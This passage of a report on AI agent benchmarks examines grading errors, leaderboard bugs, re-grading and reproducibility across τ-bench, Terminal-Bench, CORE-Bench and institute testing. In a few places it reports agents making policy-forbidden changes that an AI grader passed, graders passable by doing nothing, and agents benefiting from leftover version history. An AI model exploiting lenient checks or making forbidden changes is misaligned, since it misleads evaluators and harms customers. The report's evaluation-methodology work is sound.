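Liu instead took the agent's tool calls from the logs, replayed them in a fresh copy of the environment and applied the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, while Tool-Calling's barely moved, so the 13-point gap became a tie when averaged over the nine models. The Generalist still trailed with seven of them, by three points or less in five cases, but it led by 11 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With only 40 to 82 trials per model, the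 small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

The corrected score is fairer, but it does not show that the Generalist completed 43% of the tasks, because most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. τ-bench passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged on those tasks, including one that does nothing. The Generalist's accuracy on tasks that require a change to the database is better evidence, and it rose from 28% to 33%. In 23 conversations on these tasks, the agent had made the required change but the leaderboard had recorded a failure.

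### Doubled costs and the grader's actions

The leaderboard calculated the cost of a run by adding up the costs of all logged model calls. In many runs, the logging library recorded the same call twice, once in a wrapper and once in the provider's software inside it. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 showed exactly double the true cost and 46 showed the correct cost. For example, the leaderboard lists $149.98 for Tool-Calling with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort, but the run cost $74.99.

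The error doubled some costs but not others, depending on the scaffold and the model's provider, so it can distort comparisons between agents. This weakens the leaderboard result described earlier, that the generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, because both benchmarks in those comparisons had logging errors. A doubling is too small to explain the ninefold cost difference between two web-browsing setups.

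Another error affected the saved transcripts. τ-bench's environment lists every action performed in it. To work out what the final database should contain, the grader resets the data and performs the reference solution in the same environment, which adds the solution's actions to the same list. The leaderboard saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete reference solution. A model trained on these records is therefore partly trained on the reference solutions.

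Removing the extra actions is harder than cutting off the end of each record. When the Generalist transferred a customer, the grader ran before the scaffold added its closing message, so the grader's actions are in the middle of the record. In his first audit, Liu looked for them only at the end, so he counted 73 graded Generalist trials as ungraded. He published a correction in November.

### Three re-grades of τ²-bench

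τ²-bench includes a re-grading command that is meant to keep old results comparable. Liu applied four versions of the software to public transcripts and found three quite different outcomes.

The developers properly announced the first change, release 1.0.1, which fixed errors in the grading of banking tasks. They warned in the release notes that scores from before and after were not comparable. In the transcripts Liu checked, re-grading changed some failures to passes but did not change any passes to failures. Even so, the correction reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among the 17 submissions on the leaderboard, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

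Release 1.0.0 changed the success criteria of 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its notes listed the fixes but included no warning that new scores might not be comparable with older ones. When Liu re-graded four older result files, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The changes in score ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped ranks.

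The third outcome came from a bug in how the re-grading command recognised solo mode. In this mode, which produced some of the telecom transcripts, one agent works without a simulated customer and uses the customer's tools itself. The command recognised the mode by looking for one exact agent name, and four files had a slightly different name. For those files, it built an environment without the customer's tools, so every replayed call to those tools failed. The command printed a warning after each failure and continued, and the final state lacked the changes the calls should have made. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. Another file, which had the name the command looked for, kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

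Liu reported the leaderboard's three errors on 3 September 2026. Its maintainers reproduced all three and added notices dated 5 October. In the notices, they explain that costs are unevenly overstated, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound and that users should remove the reference actions from the saved records. As of 3 November, they had not recalculated the costs or corrected the archived records. The maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom bug was still waiting for approval.

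Notices on a web page don't reach people who have already copied a score or downloaded the records. The leaderboard had done more than post a notice about an earlier error. According to its *TAU-bench Airline* page, it removed all results for a third scaffold in December 2025 because the scaffold's example conversations included tasks from the test.

### A grader that repeats itself and is wrong

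Many companies use a language model to judge whether their agents succeeded, because real customer requests have no reference solution. Running such a grader twice on the same transcripts tests its consistency but reveals little about its accuracy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, for 2,160 trials in total, and had GPT-4.1-mini grade each transcript twice. Its two verdicts matched in 98.2% of trials, but it agreed with the benchmark's grader in only 56.2%.

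The two figures are compatible because the model passed nearly every trial it graded. Im's counts imply that it passed about 96% of them, including 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark's grader had failed. Two graders that each passed 96% of trials at random would agree with each other 92% of the time. A grader that passed every trial would always agree with itself but would agree with the benchmark 53% of the time.

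This comparison alone does not show which grader was right, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the trials without seeing any verdicts. When the sample was weighted to represent all 2,160 trials, the benchmark's grader matched the human labels on task success in 82% of trials. The model grader matched them in 58%, compared with 57% for passing every trial. The benchmark's grader rejected work that the people accepted in 11% of trials and accepted work that they rejected in 7%.

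The grading model was worst at detecting forbidden changes. In one trial, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancelled it, the conversation ended politely, and the model passed the trial. The model passed all 11 trials that human labelers had marked as containing forbidden changes, even with the policy in its prompt. The strongest model Im tried passed 6 of the 11 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the trials that the agents had handled correctly.

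The human labels also have limits. Both labellers worked for the same organisation, and they agreed in only 74% of trials on whether an agent had followed the policy, even after a meeting to settle the criteria.

A grader can give consistent results even when its expected answer is wrong. *ProbeAgent* (2026) graded reference solutions 225 times across 72 environments and found no variation in the results. A separate check of 20 environments found one with a wrong expected value and five more with unclear output format requirements.

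### How often verdicts are wrong

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 trials in which agents operated websites or desktop programs and that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every trial, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The paper concludes that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% interval, 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the trials, the grader rejected a completed task, and in another 4.7%, the task was impossible.

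| Benchmark | Failures audited | Grader errors | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| WorkArena (office administration) | 24 | 0 | 0 |

WebArena's grader rejected correct answers that did not match the expected text. AssistantBench sent agents to search engines that no longer worked or that blocked them with a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

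These errors can change a score by several points. Suppose an agent scores 40% and the audit's rates apply to its failures. Correcting the grader errors would raise the score to about 46%, and removing the impossible tasks would raise it to about 48%. The rates are uncertain, however. On the 104 trials that everyone reviewed, individual reviewers considered between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong.

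Because Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, their corrections can only raise scores. Wrong passes may be at least as common. *Veritas* (2026) tested official graders on deliberately flawed solutions and found that most of the graders' errors were too generous. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the grader gave full marks to the correct repair with one piece missing. On τ²-bench, 57 of the 146 audited tasks had weak checks. Some checks accepted a nearly correct result, and others relied on a database comparison that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

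A second automatic grader can help find verdicts that may be wrong, but people still have to decide which grader is right. *VeriCUA* (2026) contradicted the official verdict in 81 of 814 computer-use trials. In a separate test on OSWorld, it passed 28 trials that the official grader had failed, and the official grader was wrong in about 18 of them.

### CORE-Bench from 42% to 95%

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the leaderboard's team, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score rose from 42% to 95% after a change of scaffold and manual corrections to the grading. Replacing the leaderboard's CORE-Agent scaffold with Claude Code raised the score to 78% under the old grading, so the scaffold accounts for about two-thirds of the increase.

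Because results can vary slightly between runs, the benchmark's developers ran each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a statistical interval around the three results. When all three results were identical, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected rounded answers, as described earlier. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and changed eight failures to passes. It also removed a task that relied on a dataset no longer available online.

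When the benchmark was new, the best agents scored about 20%, so these errors had little effect. They became visible when agents could solve most of the tasks, often by methods the developers had not expected. Anthropic advises assuming that a task is probably broken if a leading model fails it in every one of many trials. It also suggests using each task's reference solution to check that the grader accepts a correct answer.

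The corrected score is not comparable with the rest of the table. The *CORE-Bench Hard* page lists Opus 4.5 with Claude Code at 77.78%, or 95.5% with manual validation, and Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code at 62.22%, with no corrected figure. The gap between them is 16 points under the same grading, but 33 points if Opus 4.5's corrected score is used. The team also reported no check of Opus 4.5's passes, and rechecking only one agent's failures will favour that agent.

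### The repair of Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by language models and attempts to cheat its graders before release. Within months, users had reported more than 50 possible defects. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how they used three language-model agents to find the faults. The first collected user reports, task files and old transcripts, the second looked for defects and proposed repairs, and the third challenged the findings and ran the reference solution. The maintainers then decided what to change. The published accuracy figures imply that the agents flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired, so they missed eight and flagged 15 that the maintainers left unchanged.

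The most common fault was a mismatch between the instructions and the tests, which affected 57% of the repaired tasks. In one task, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL database query, but the tests checked for output from a different system, Spark SQL. In 43% of the repaired tasks, software or web content had changed since the release, and in 29% the time, memory or other resources were too limited. Some tasks had more than one fault.

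The team then ran 19 agents on both versions. The rankings were very similar (rank correlation 0.958), but some scores changed by as much as 12 points and agents moved by up to three places. The solve rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, which accounted for most of the change on the repaired tasks. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the new version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so these agents gained little when the tasks became solvable, and some repairs made the tests stricter.

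Because these were new runs, chance also contributed to the differences between the versions. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12 points, the most of any agent tested, so its gain probably overstates how much the repairs raised its score.

### How to link an old version to a new one

These cases suggest a procedure for changing a test while keeping its scores interpretable. The first step, taken before anyone finds a fault, is to save the raw outcome of each trial: the final files or database, the transcript, the reason the trial ended and whether the grader ran. Liu could correct the Generalist's scores only because the leaderboard had saved its logs. The record should label each action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's. For computer-use agents, it should also include screenshots. Without them, the two models in Dong and colleagues' audit found 8 and 6 grader errors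 instead of 14 and 10.

Each score should also be published with the exact version of the grader and the tasks. Terminal-Bench makes this easy by including the version number in the command that starts a run. If the grader is a language model, the published details should include the model's version and prompt.

If only the grader has changed, the tester should re-grade saved outcomes. The agent's behaviour is then the same under both graders, so if grading is repeatable, every changed verdict comes from the revision. The tester should first check that the re-grading software reproduces the old scores under the old rules. The software should stop if many replayed tool calls give different results from the originals. This check would have caught the telecom bug.

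Changes to the instructions, environment or resource limits require new trials, because the agent might have acted differently. The tester should run the same agents on both versions, with the same model versions and scaffolds. Suppose a revision changes 28 of 89 tasks, as in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and an agent gets five trials per task on each version. If results vary within tasks as much as they did for the SWE-bench agent discussed earlier (σ_w² ≈ 0.113), the change in its score has a standard error of

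$$\frac{1}{89}\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.113\times89}{5}}\approx2.3\text{ points}.$$

Differences on the 61 unchanged tasks are due only to chance, so the tester can compare results on just the 28 revised tasks. Replacing the 89 under the square root with 28 reduces the standard error to 1.3 points. Rerunning some unchanged tasks is still useful as a control. If their results shift by more than chance would explain, something other than the revision has changed, such as the model's server.

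The tester should then publish a list of every changed verdict, by task and agent, with the old and new scores. An average can hide most of the changes, because new passes cancel new failures. In the airline re-grade, nearly 10% of the verdicts changed, but no score moved by more than 7 points. The list also lets others check whether each change was a correction or a new mistake.

Until these results are available, old and new scores belong in separate series. Even afterwards, a conversion formula may be too crude for individual agents. For Terminal-Bench, the best-fitting line is

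$$\text{score on 2.1}=2.1+1.04\times\text{score on 2.0},$$

with scores in percent. An agent with 60% on the old version would get about 64.5% on the new one. But Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above the line, which is enough to change its rank. The formula can describe the average effect of the repairs, but it cannot replace a new run.

Several projects already separate scores from different versions of a test or warn against comparing them directly. τ²-bench puts results from its 2.0 release on a separate leaderboard tab with a warning. The Princeton reliability project has one page for the original 50 airline tasks and another for the 26 without known faults, with all its measures recalculated for the smaller set. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of tests, warns that its version of the τ²-bench banking tasks uses different search tools, so its scores are not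 directly comparable with the official ones.

### When a repair is worth the break

After a test is repaired, a developer who has followed an agent's score for a year can't tell from the scores alone whether a jump came from the agent or the test, and older models may no longer be available to rerun. For rough comparisons, an imperfect test may be good enough, since Terminal-Bench's rankings hardly changed after its repair. Some faults also have no effect on scores. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a tool fault that could affect the verdicts on 1,135 of 2,285 tasks, but it changed none of the verdicts the researchers checked.

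An uncorrected fault matters more when agents are good or their scores are close. If an agent can solve nearly every task, most of its recorded failures will be false, because they will come from broken tasks. A lenient grader instead hides real failures and rewards changes that merely satisfy the test.

Users of a benchmark may repair it themselves if its maintainers do not. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two language models, describes repairing outdated software in nine Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, giving every task a three-hour limit and changing graders in SWE-bench Pro. Such repairs may be sensible, but if every company makes its own, scores reported under the same benchmark name come from different tests.

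Preserving a series of comparable scores also becomes less useful as agents improve. By September 2026, four months after the release of Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-6 Astra had reached 87.4% on it, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, which now lists the leaderboard as archived. Maintainers should therefore usually repair faults that change verdicts, publish the repairs in numbered releases, and keep the old version available for comparisons. But if the grader changes while a developer is partway through comparing an old agent with a new one, the two agents' scores are no longer comparable, so it is better to finish with the faulty version or re-grade both agents' saved outcomes with the repaired grader.

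## What test reports disclose and whether other laboratories can repeat them

To repeat a test, a laboratory first has to find out exactly what the original team ran. Moghadasi and Ghaderi could not determine this for the two conflicting SWE-bench scores described at the start, so in May 2026 they published an audit of twelve benchmark papers. Eight introduced agent benchmarks, and four introduced static benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions without tools or an environment.

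The audit has five fields. A paper scores 1 on a field if it discloses all the required information, 0.5 if it discloses some and 0 if it discloses none. Its overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on the fields that apply.

| Field | Information required | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Versions of the tasks and grader, subset used | 0.56 | 1.00 |
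| Harness specification | Scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule, container image | 0.44 | – |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, trials per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Number of failures of each kind, by task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

A paper that identifies a container only by its label earns half a point, because the label can be reassigned to a different container. Full marks require a digest, a long code calculated from the container's contents that changes if they do. None of the eight agent papers gave one. AgentBench, a collection of eight test environments, scored highest among them (0.70), partly because its paper reports how often trials ended in each of five ways. The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20. It gives the number of tasks and the sampling method, but no version numbers,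 running costs or failure counts.

One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some of the scores are inconsistent. The paper on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, got full marks for cost because it reports the computation used in training. The SWE-bench paper also reports training computation but got zero. Giving MBPP zero as well would lower the average for static papers from 0.66 to 0.59. Removing the harness field would slightly lower the agent papers' average, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this field pulls the average down.

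The audit measures disclosure, so a badly designed experiment can still score 1 if its paper describes it fully. It covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later reports of agents' scores may disclose more or less. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they conclude that test software should record the details automatically. They provide additions of about 30 lines that make two open-source agent programs write a record at the end of each run. Their checking program detects missing fields but would accept an implausible temperature setting such as 999.

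### When several institutes run the same test

Small differences in how a test is run can change the result, even when the testers cooperate. In late 2024, government AI safety institutes in Singapore, the UK and the US each tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's, even though Singapore and the US had put the same eight worked examples in the prompt.

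The three institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and allowed different amounts of text for reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points, which is about two standard errors if the published margins are standard errors, so the setups may still have differed.

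The network's first exercise with agents followed in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. In the cybersecurity part, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from InterCode. The agent had to find a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking a code. Each task had ten trials, at temperature 0.7 and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institutes first ran this baseline to check that their setups were consistent, then each changed different settings. The main results do not give each institute's score separately, so readers cannot tell how closely the three institutes' results agreed.

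The exercise found that the same setting can affect two models differently. On InterCode, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score by about 39%. Model F was less sensitive, perhaps because its other sampling settings restricted it to the most likely tokens, while Model E had no such restriction. Temperature alone therefore doesn't fully describe how a model was sampled. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models and says that Model F declined, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the mistake. Readers can catch the error only because the full report includes the detailed results.

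Faults in the environment were a bigger problem. Both agents failed all ten trials of one InterCode task, in which the container could not reach an online file that opened normally in a browser. The instructions for another task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten trials to fail. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed trials and 40% of Model F's. The effect on the scores is unknown, because an agent can encounter an error message but fail for another reason.

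Laboratories that run a test with the same container and instructions will all reproduce its faults, so close agreement between their results does not show that the test is valid.

The other part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information when given tasks in nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests, once for each model and language. The other institutes translated tasks and graded transcripts, so this part mostly compared how the institutes graded. Seah and colleagues report that some graders forced unclear cases into pass or fail, while others more readily marked them as impossible to assess. The two language models used as judges disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases on average.

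### Checking a developer's published score

Outside researchers can overturn a published comparison by rerunning it, as Kapoor and colleagues did when they retested HumanEval agents. Epoch AI also tests models, but it uses its own scaffold, so a difference between its score and the developer's may come from the setup. To replicate a test, a laboratory has to know the original configuration and match it.

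The safety institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has since published general advice for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends trying a few tasks first (it suggests two to five), checking that the results broadly match the developer's, and investigating large discrepancies. Five tasks are enough to notice that a provider's service is broken, but little else, because if a model solves half of all tasks, its score on five of them has a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

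Checking for errors only when scores differ can also leave some undetected. Singapore's institute found its mistake because its score was too low. If a second fault had cancelled out the first, the score would have matched the others and nobody would have looked for either. A laboratory can reduce this risk by reading a random sample of transcripts whether or not the scores match. It can also register its configuration in advance, as the institutes discussed after the 2024 exercise, so that it can't keep adjusting the setup until it gets the expected score.

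### What official guidance asks for

The main US guidance, NIST's AI 800-2, is a set of voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST announced the draft on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. The international network's guidance still linked to the draft in July 2026, so NIST had probably not published a final version by then.

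According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft asks evaluators to document test settings, track results, report their uncertainty and share details of the evaluation. It suggests they consider publishing each task's result as well as the average, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers, who include the team behind the consistency study described earlier, want the final version to make repeated trials a basic requirement. The draft presents the number of trials per task mainly as a choice between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also want reports to show how much each task's results vary, and they propose adopting the consistency study's tests of rewording, faulty tools and stated confidence.

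The Princeton researchers' strongest example is their check of τ-bench transcripts against a list of rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for all models, which an average score would not have revealed. Some testers need only part of the Princeton programme. A developer checking for a regression, for example, may need repeated trials but not a measure of the agent's confidence.

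The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the full logs of both the tested model and any model used as a judge, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. It also advises them to label each run as debugging, development or final, and to record which settings they tried and discarded. Without these records, a reader cannot tell whether a score came from a planned test or was the best of twenty attempts. The guidance does not cover agent tests, but the Network says many of its practices apply to them.

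### A sufficient record

These proposals cover different parts of what another laboratory needs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's record format identifies the configuration precisely, down to the container digest, but has no fields for memory limits, excluded trials or transcripts. The network's guidance covers logs well but refers readers elsewhere for scaffolds and containers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), adds the purpose of the test and any conflict of interest, such as financial ties between tester and developer.

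The following record combines them for an invented test on SWE-bench Verified:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | model-x-2026-08-14, from the developer's own service, 3–5 November 2026 |
| Scaffold | mini-SWE-agent, commit 4f2c9e1, with the full prompt and tool list |
| Container images | A file with the SHA-256 digest for each task |
| Resource limits | 4 processor cores, 8 GB of memory guaranteed and 24 GB maximum, 250 steps, 2 hours, no internet |
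| Tasks and grader | All 500 tasks, with the commits of the dataset and the grading code |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, high reasoning effort, no seed available |
| Trials | 4 per task, 2,000 in total |
| Excluded trials | 11 server failures, listed by task |
| Result | 1,312 successes in the other 1,989 trials |
| Cost | 1.6 billion input tokens, 30 million output tokens, $3,700 |
| Transcripts | All 2,000, including the excluded trials, with the grader's output |

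The entry for excluded trials lets readers recalculate the score. Here the score is 66.0% without the 11 excluded trials and 65.6% if they count as failures, so the choice hardly matters. If the tester had excluded 120 trials, the same 1,312 successes would give 69.8% without them and 65.6% if they count as failures, a difference large enough to change a ranking.

The tester must store the container image as well as its digest, because the digest only identifies the image, and rebuilding the image from instructions can produce a different one. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, provides a build command, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that the resulting image's digest varies from build to build. Even with the stored image, another laboratory may be unable to repeat a test of a closed model if the provider changes or withdraws the model.

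### Public and private tasks

Publishing all of a test's materials makes it easier to repeat but can also make it invalid. Developers may train on the public tasks, deliberately or not, and later scores may then reflect memorization. ISED Canada notes that publishers can put a distinctive marker, called a "canary string", in the data to help detect such training, but that keeping public information out of training data is difficult. Publishing transcripts carries the same risk because they contain the tasks and often the solutions.

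Private tasks avoid much of this problem, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes such as the wrong file name in InterCode. The tasks also aren't fully private when the tester uses a commercial model, since every trial sends the task to the provider's servers. The tester has to trust the provider not to keep the text or train on it.

Some test material is dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain instructions for building one, and a detailed account of how someone got around a model's safeguards (a jailbreak) shows others how to do it. ISED Canada recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the model's developer. The public might learn how experts wrote and checked the tasks and see a few harmless examples. Trusted bodies could inspect sensitive material under suitable controls,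 and the developer could receive details of the vulnerabilities it needs to fix.

Test reports can withhold more than safety requires. The 2025 joint exercise did not name its models, although two of its aims were to improve testing methods and build common practices. Another laboratory can obtain Cybench and InterCode and copy the published settings, but it doesn't know which models to test.

### Reruns by third parties, partial releases and delayed releases

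A trusted third party can hold the private tasks and run everyone's agents on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes an official programme that uses test data the models have not seen, starting with models that process images and text. This arrangement protects the data and gives each model the same test. The public must still trust the institution's graders and software, and the GSM8K exercise showed that government institutes make ordinary programming mistakes too. A second institution should therefore be able to inspect the private tasks and regrade some saved trials.

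With a partial release, the tester publishes some tasks and keeps the rest private. Outsiders can check the public part, and a much higher score on public tasks than on private ones suggests that the model has seen the public tasks. The comparison works only if the two parts are equally difficult, which a random split makes likely, and if the private part is large enough. Suppose an agent scores 70% on 400 public tasks and 60% on 100 private ones. With one trial per task, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, so the 10-point gap is less than two standard errors. With 250 tasks in each part, the standard error would be about 4.2 points, and the same gap would be clearer evidence. ISED Canada also favours withholding a large share, because developers can use the released tasks to generate similar training data.

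With delayed release, the tasks stay private while the test is in use and are published when a new set replaces them. Outsiders can then check every task and old transcript, but any errors they find come too late to affect decisions already based on the scores. The maintainers of a long-running benchmark can combine these methods by letting a second institution check the private tasks now, publishing a sample for everyone else and releasing the rest later. Hazardous tasks may be no safer to publish later, so access to them may always have to be limited to trusted reviewers.

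### The cost of repeating a test

Cost limits all of these checks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a full run of a large agent benchmark costs thousands of dollars per model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's trials cost about $1.84 each on average, though its logging errors may have inflated that figure. At that price, the 2,000 trials in the example would cost about $3,700. In the joint cybersecurity exercise, the token limit allowed each model almost 3 billion tokens in the baseline alone. The institutes had time to test only two alternative prompts and two changes to the tools.

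Re-grading saved trials costs much less, but it cannot show whether the agent would get the same score again. A laboratory with little money could check that by rerunning 100 randomly chosen tasks once each, at a twentieth of the cost of the example. If the developer had published the result of every trial, and results varied within tasks as much as they did for the SWE-bench agent discussed earlier, the 95% margin for the difference between the laboratory's and the developer's scores would be about ±7 points. This check would probably detect a ten-point discrepancy like the one that led to the audit but would usually miss a three-point one.

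## How developers turn test failures into changes to an agent

Developers also write their own product tests, which outsiders rarely see, and use the results to decide what to change next. In its January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, though teams often put off testing because they think they need hundreds. Developers can find suitable tasks in the bug tracker, the support queue, and the checks they already do by hand before a release.

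Suppose a customer complains that a support agent refunded the wrong item. The developer restores a copy of the database from before the conversation, then adds the customer's request, a reference solution, and a grader that checks the refund record. Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. It also advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid methods that the test's designers didn't expect.

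Anthropic says a small set of tasks is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. A small set can't reliably detect smaller ones. If results vary within tasks as much as they did for the SWE-bench agent discussed earlier, running each version once on 20 tasks gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 30 points. With 50 tasks, the detectable difference is about 19 points. Running each version five times reduces these figures to 13 and 8 points, which is still too coarse to detect the small improvements that developers make to a mature agent.

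### Capability and regression suites

A capability suite contains tasks that the agent usually fails, so developers can see what to work on and the score has room to rise. A regression suite contains the regression tests described earlier, and its pass rate should be close to 100%. When an agent starts passing a capability task consistently, the developer moves the task to the regression suite, which Anthropic calls "graduating" it.

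The developer then has to find harder tasks, or the capability suite stops being informative. Qodo, a code-review company, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because its tests had the model write code in a single response and missed the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built a new set of agent tests.

Developers need more than one success before they move a task into a regression suite. If a suite has 100 tasks and the agent passes each of them 99% of the time, about 63% of runs will include at least one failure. A rule that blocks a change after any failure would then block most harmless changes. The developers of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, label each test as one that always passes, usually passes or usually fails. According to the project's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide*, a new test should get the strictest label only after developers have results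 from nightly runs.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Before changing anything, the developer should rerun the failed task several times with the same version of the agent. If the agent fails once in ten trials, the cause may be a busy server or an unlucky choice by the agent. If it fails every time, the developer should also suspect the task and the grader. The developer should then read the transcripts, including those of any successful trials, to find where the failed ones went wrong. El Filali and Bedar consider this manual review, in which developers sort failures into types, to be usually the most important part of evaluation.

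The right change depends on the cause:

| Cause | Typical evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The agent followed a reasonable reading of the instructions, but the grader expected another | Rewrite or remove the task |
| Grader | The final files or database are correct, but the verdict is "fail" | Repair the grader and re-grade saved outcomes |
| Environment | A file is missing, a service times out, or unrelated tasks fail together | Repair the environment and rerun the trials |
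| Scaffold | The model lacked information it needed, misread a tool's description, or made a valid tool call that the code mishandled | Revise the prompt, tool or control code |
| Model | The model had the right information and working tools but repeatedly reasoned badly | Train the model, replace it or give the agent an easier job |

A developer who blames the agent for a failure caused by a faulty test can make the agent worse. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found tasks in one of its own benchmarks where the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions failed while those that ignored them did better, so using these results to improve an agent would have rewarded it for ignoring instructions.

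Environment faults can also look like preferences or habits of the agent. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the prompt doesn't name a provider. The agent chose Azure, but the test ran under the username "azureuser", which appeared in every file path the agent saw, so Microsoft could not tell whether the path had caused the choice. In other tests, several models chose the .NET framework on Windows, and Python or Node.js on Linux, for the same task. Microsoft recommends using neutral file paths and recording the operating system and all software versions with every result. A developer whose agent scores higher after a prompt change should check that record for automatic updates before crediting the prompt.

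A test environment can raise scores too. Anthropic noticed that Claude had an unfair advantage on some internal tasks because it could read the version history left by earlier trials.

Scaffold faults are easy to mistake for a weak model, because users only see an agent behaving badly. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that one cause was a bug in the scaffold. In some sessions, the scaffold deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of only once, so retraining the model would not have fixed this fault.

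Such bugs may be common, since developers test this part of the code lightly. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied the scaffolds of ten popular open-source agents, focusing on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and runs the tool. The projects' own tests executed an average of 44% of this code's lines, ranging from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code. The tests caught about a third of the artificial faults that the researchers planted in this code. The researchers then generated new tests automatically and found 122 real bugs, 69 of which the agents' developers had confirmed by the time the paper was submitted.

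Many teams never diagnose the failures their tests find. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, 17 of whom had trouble turning test results into improvements. Some results were too vague to act on. One tester found a training chatbot "patronizing", but the team couldn't tell from this whether to change its tone, its instructions or the length of its answers. Other results were precise but had too many possible causes. One interviewee said they had to build a separate set of tests to find out which of six interacting parts was at fault.

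Narrower tests make it easier to find the cause of a failure. A developer who suspects the search tool can give the model the right document directly. If the model then answers correctly, the search tool probably caused the failure. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends testing particular behaviours, such as whether a coding agent checks its work before submitting it, because developers can't tell what went wrong from a drop in an overall score.

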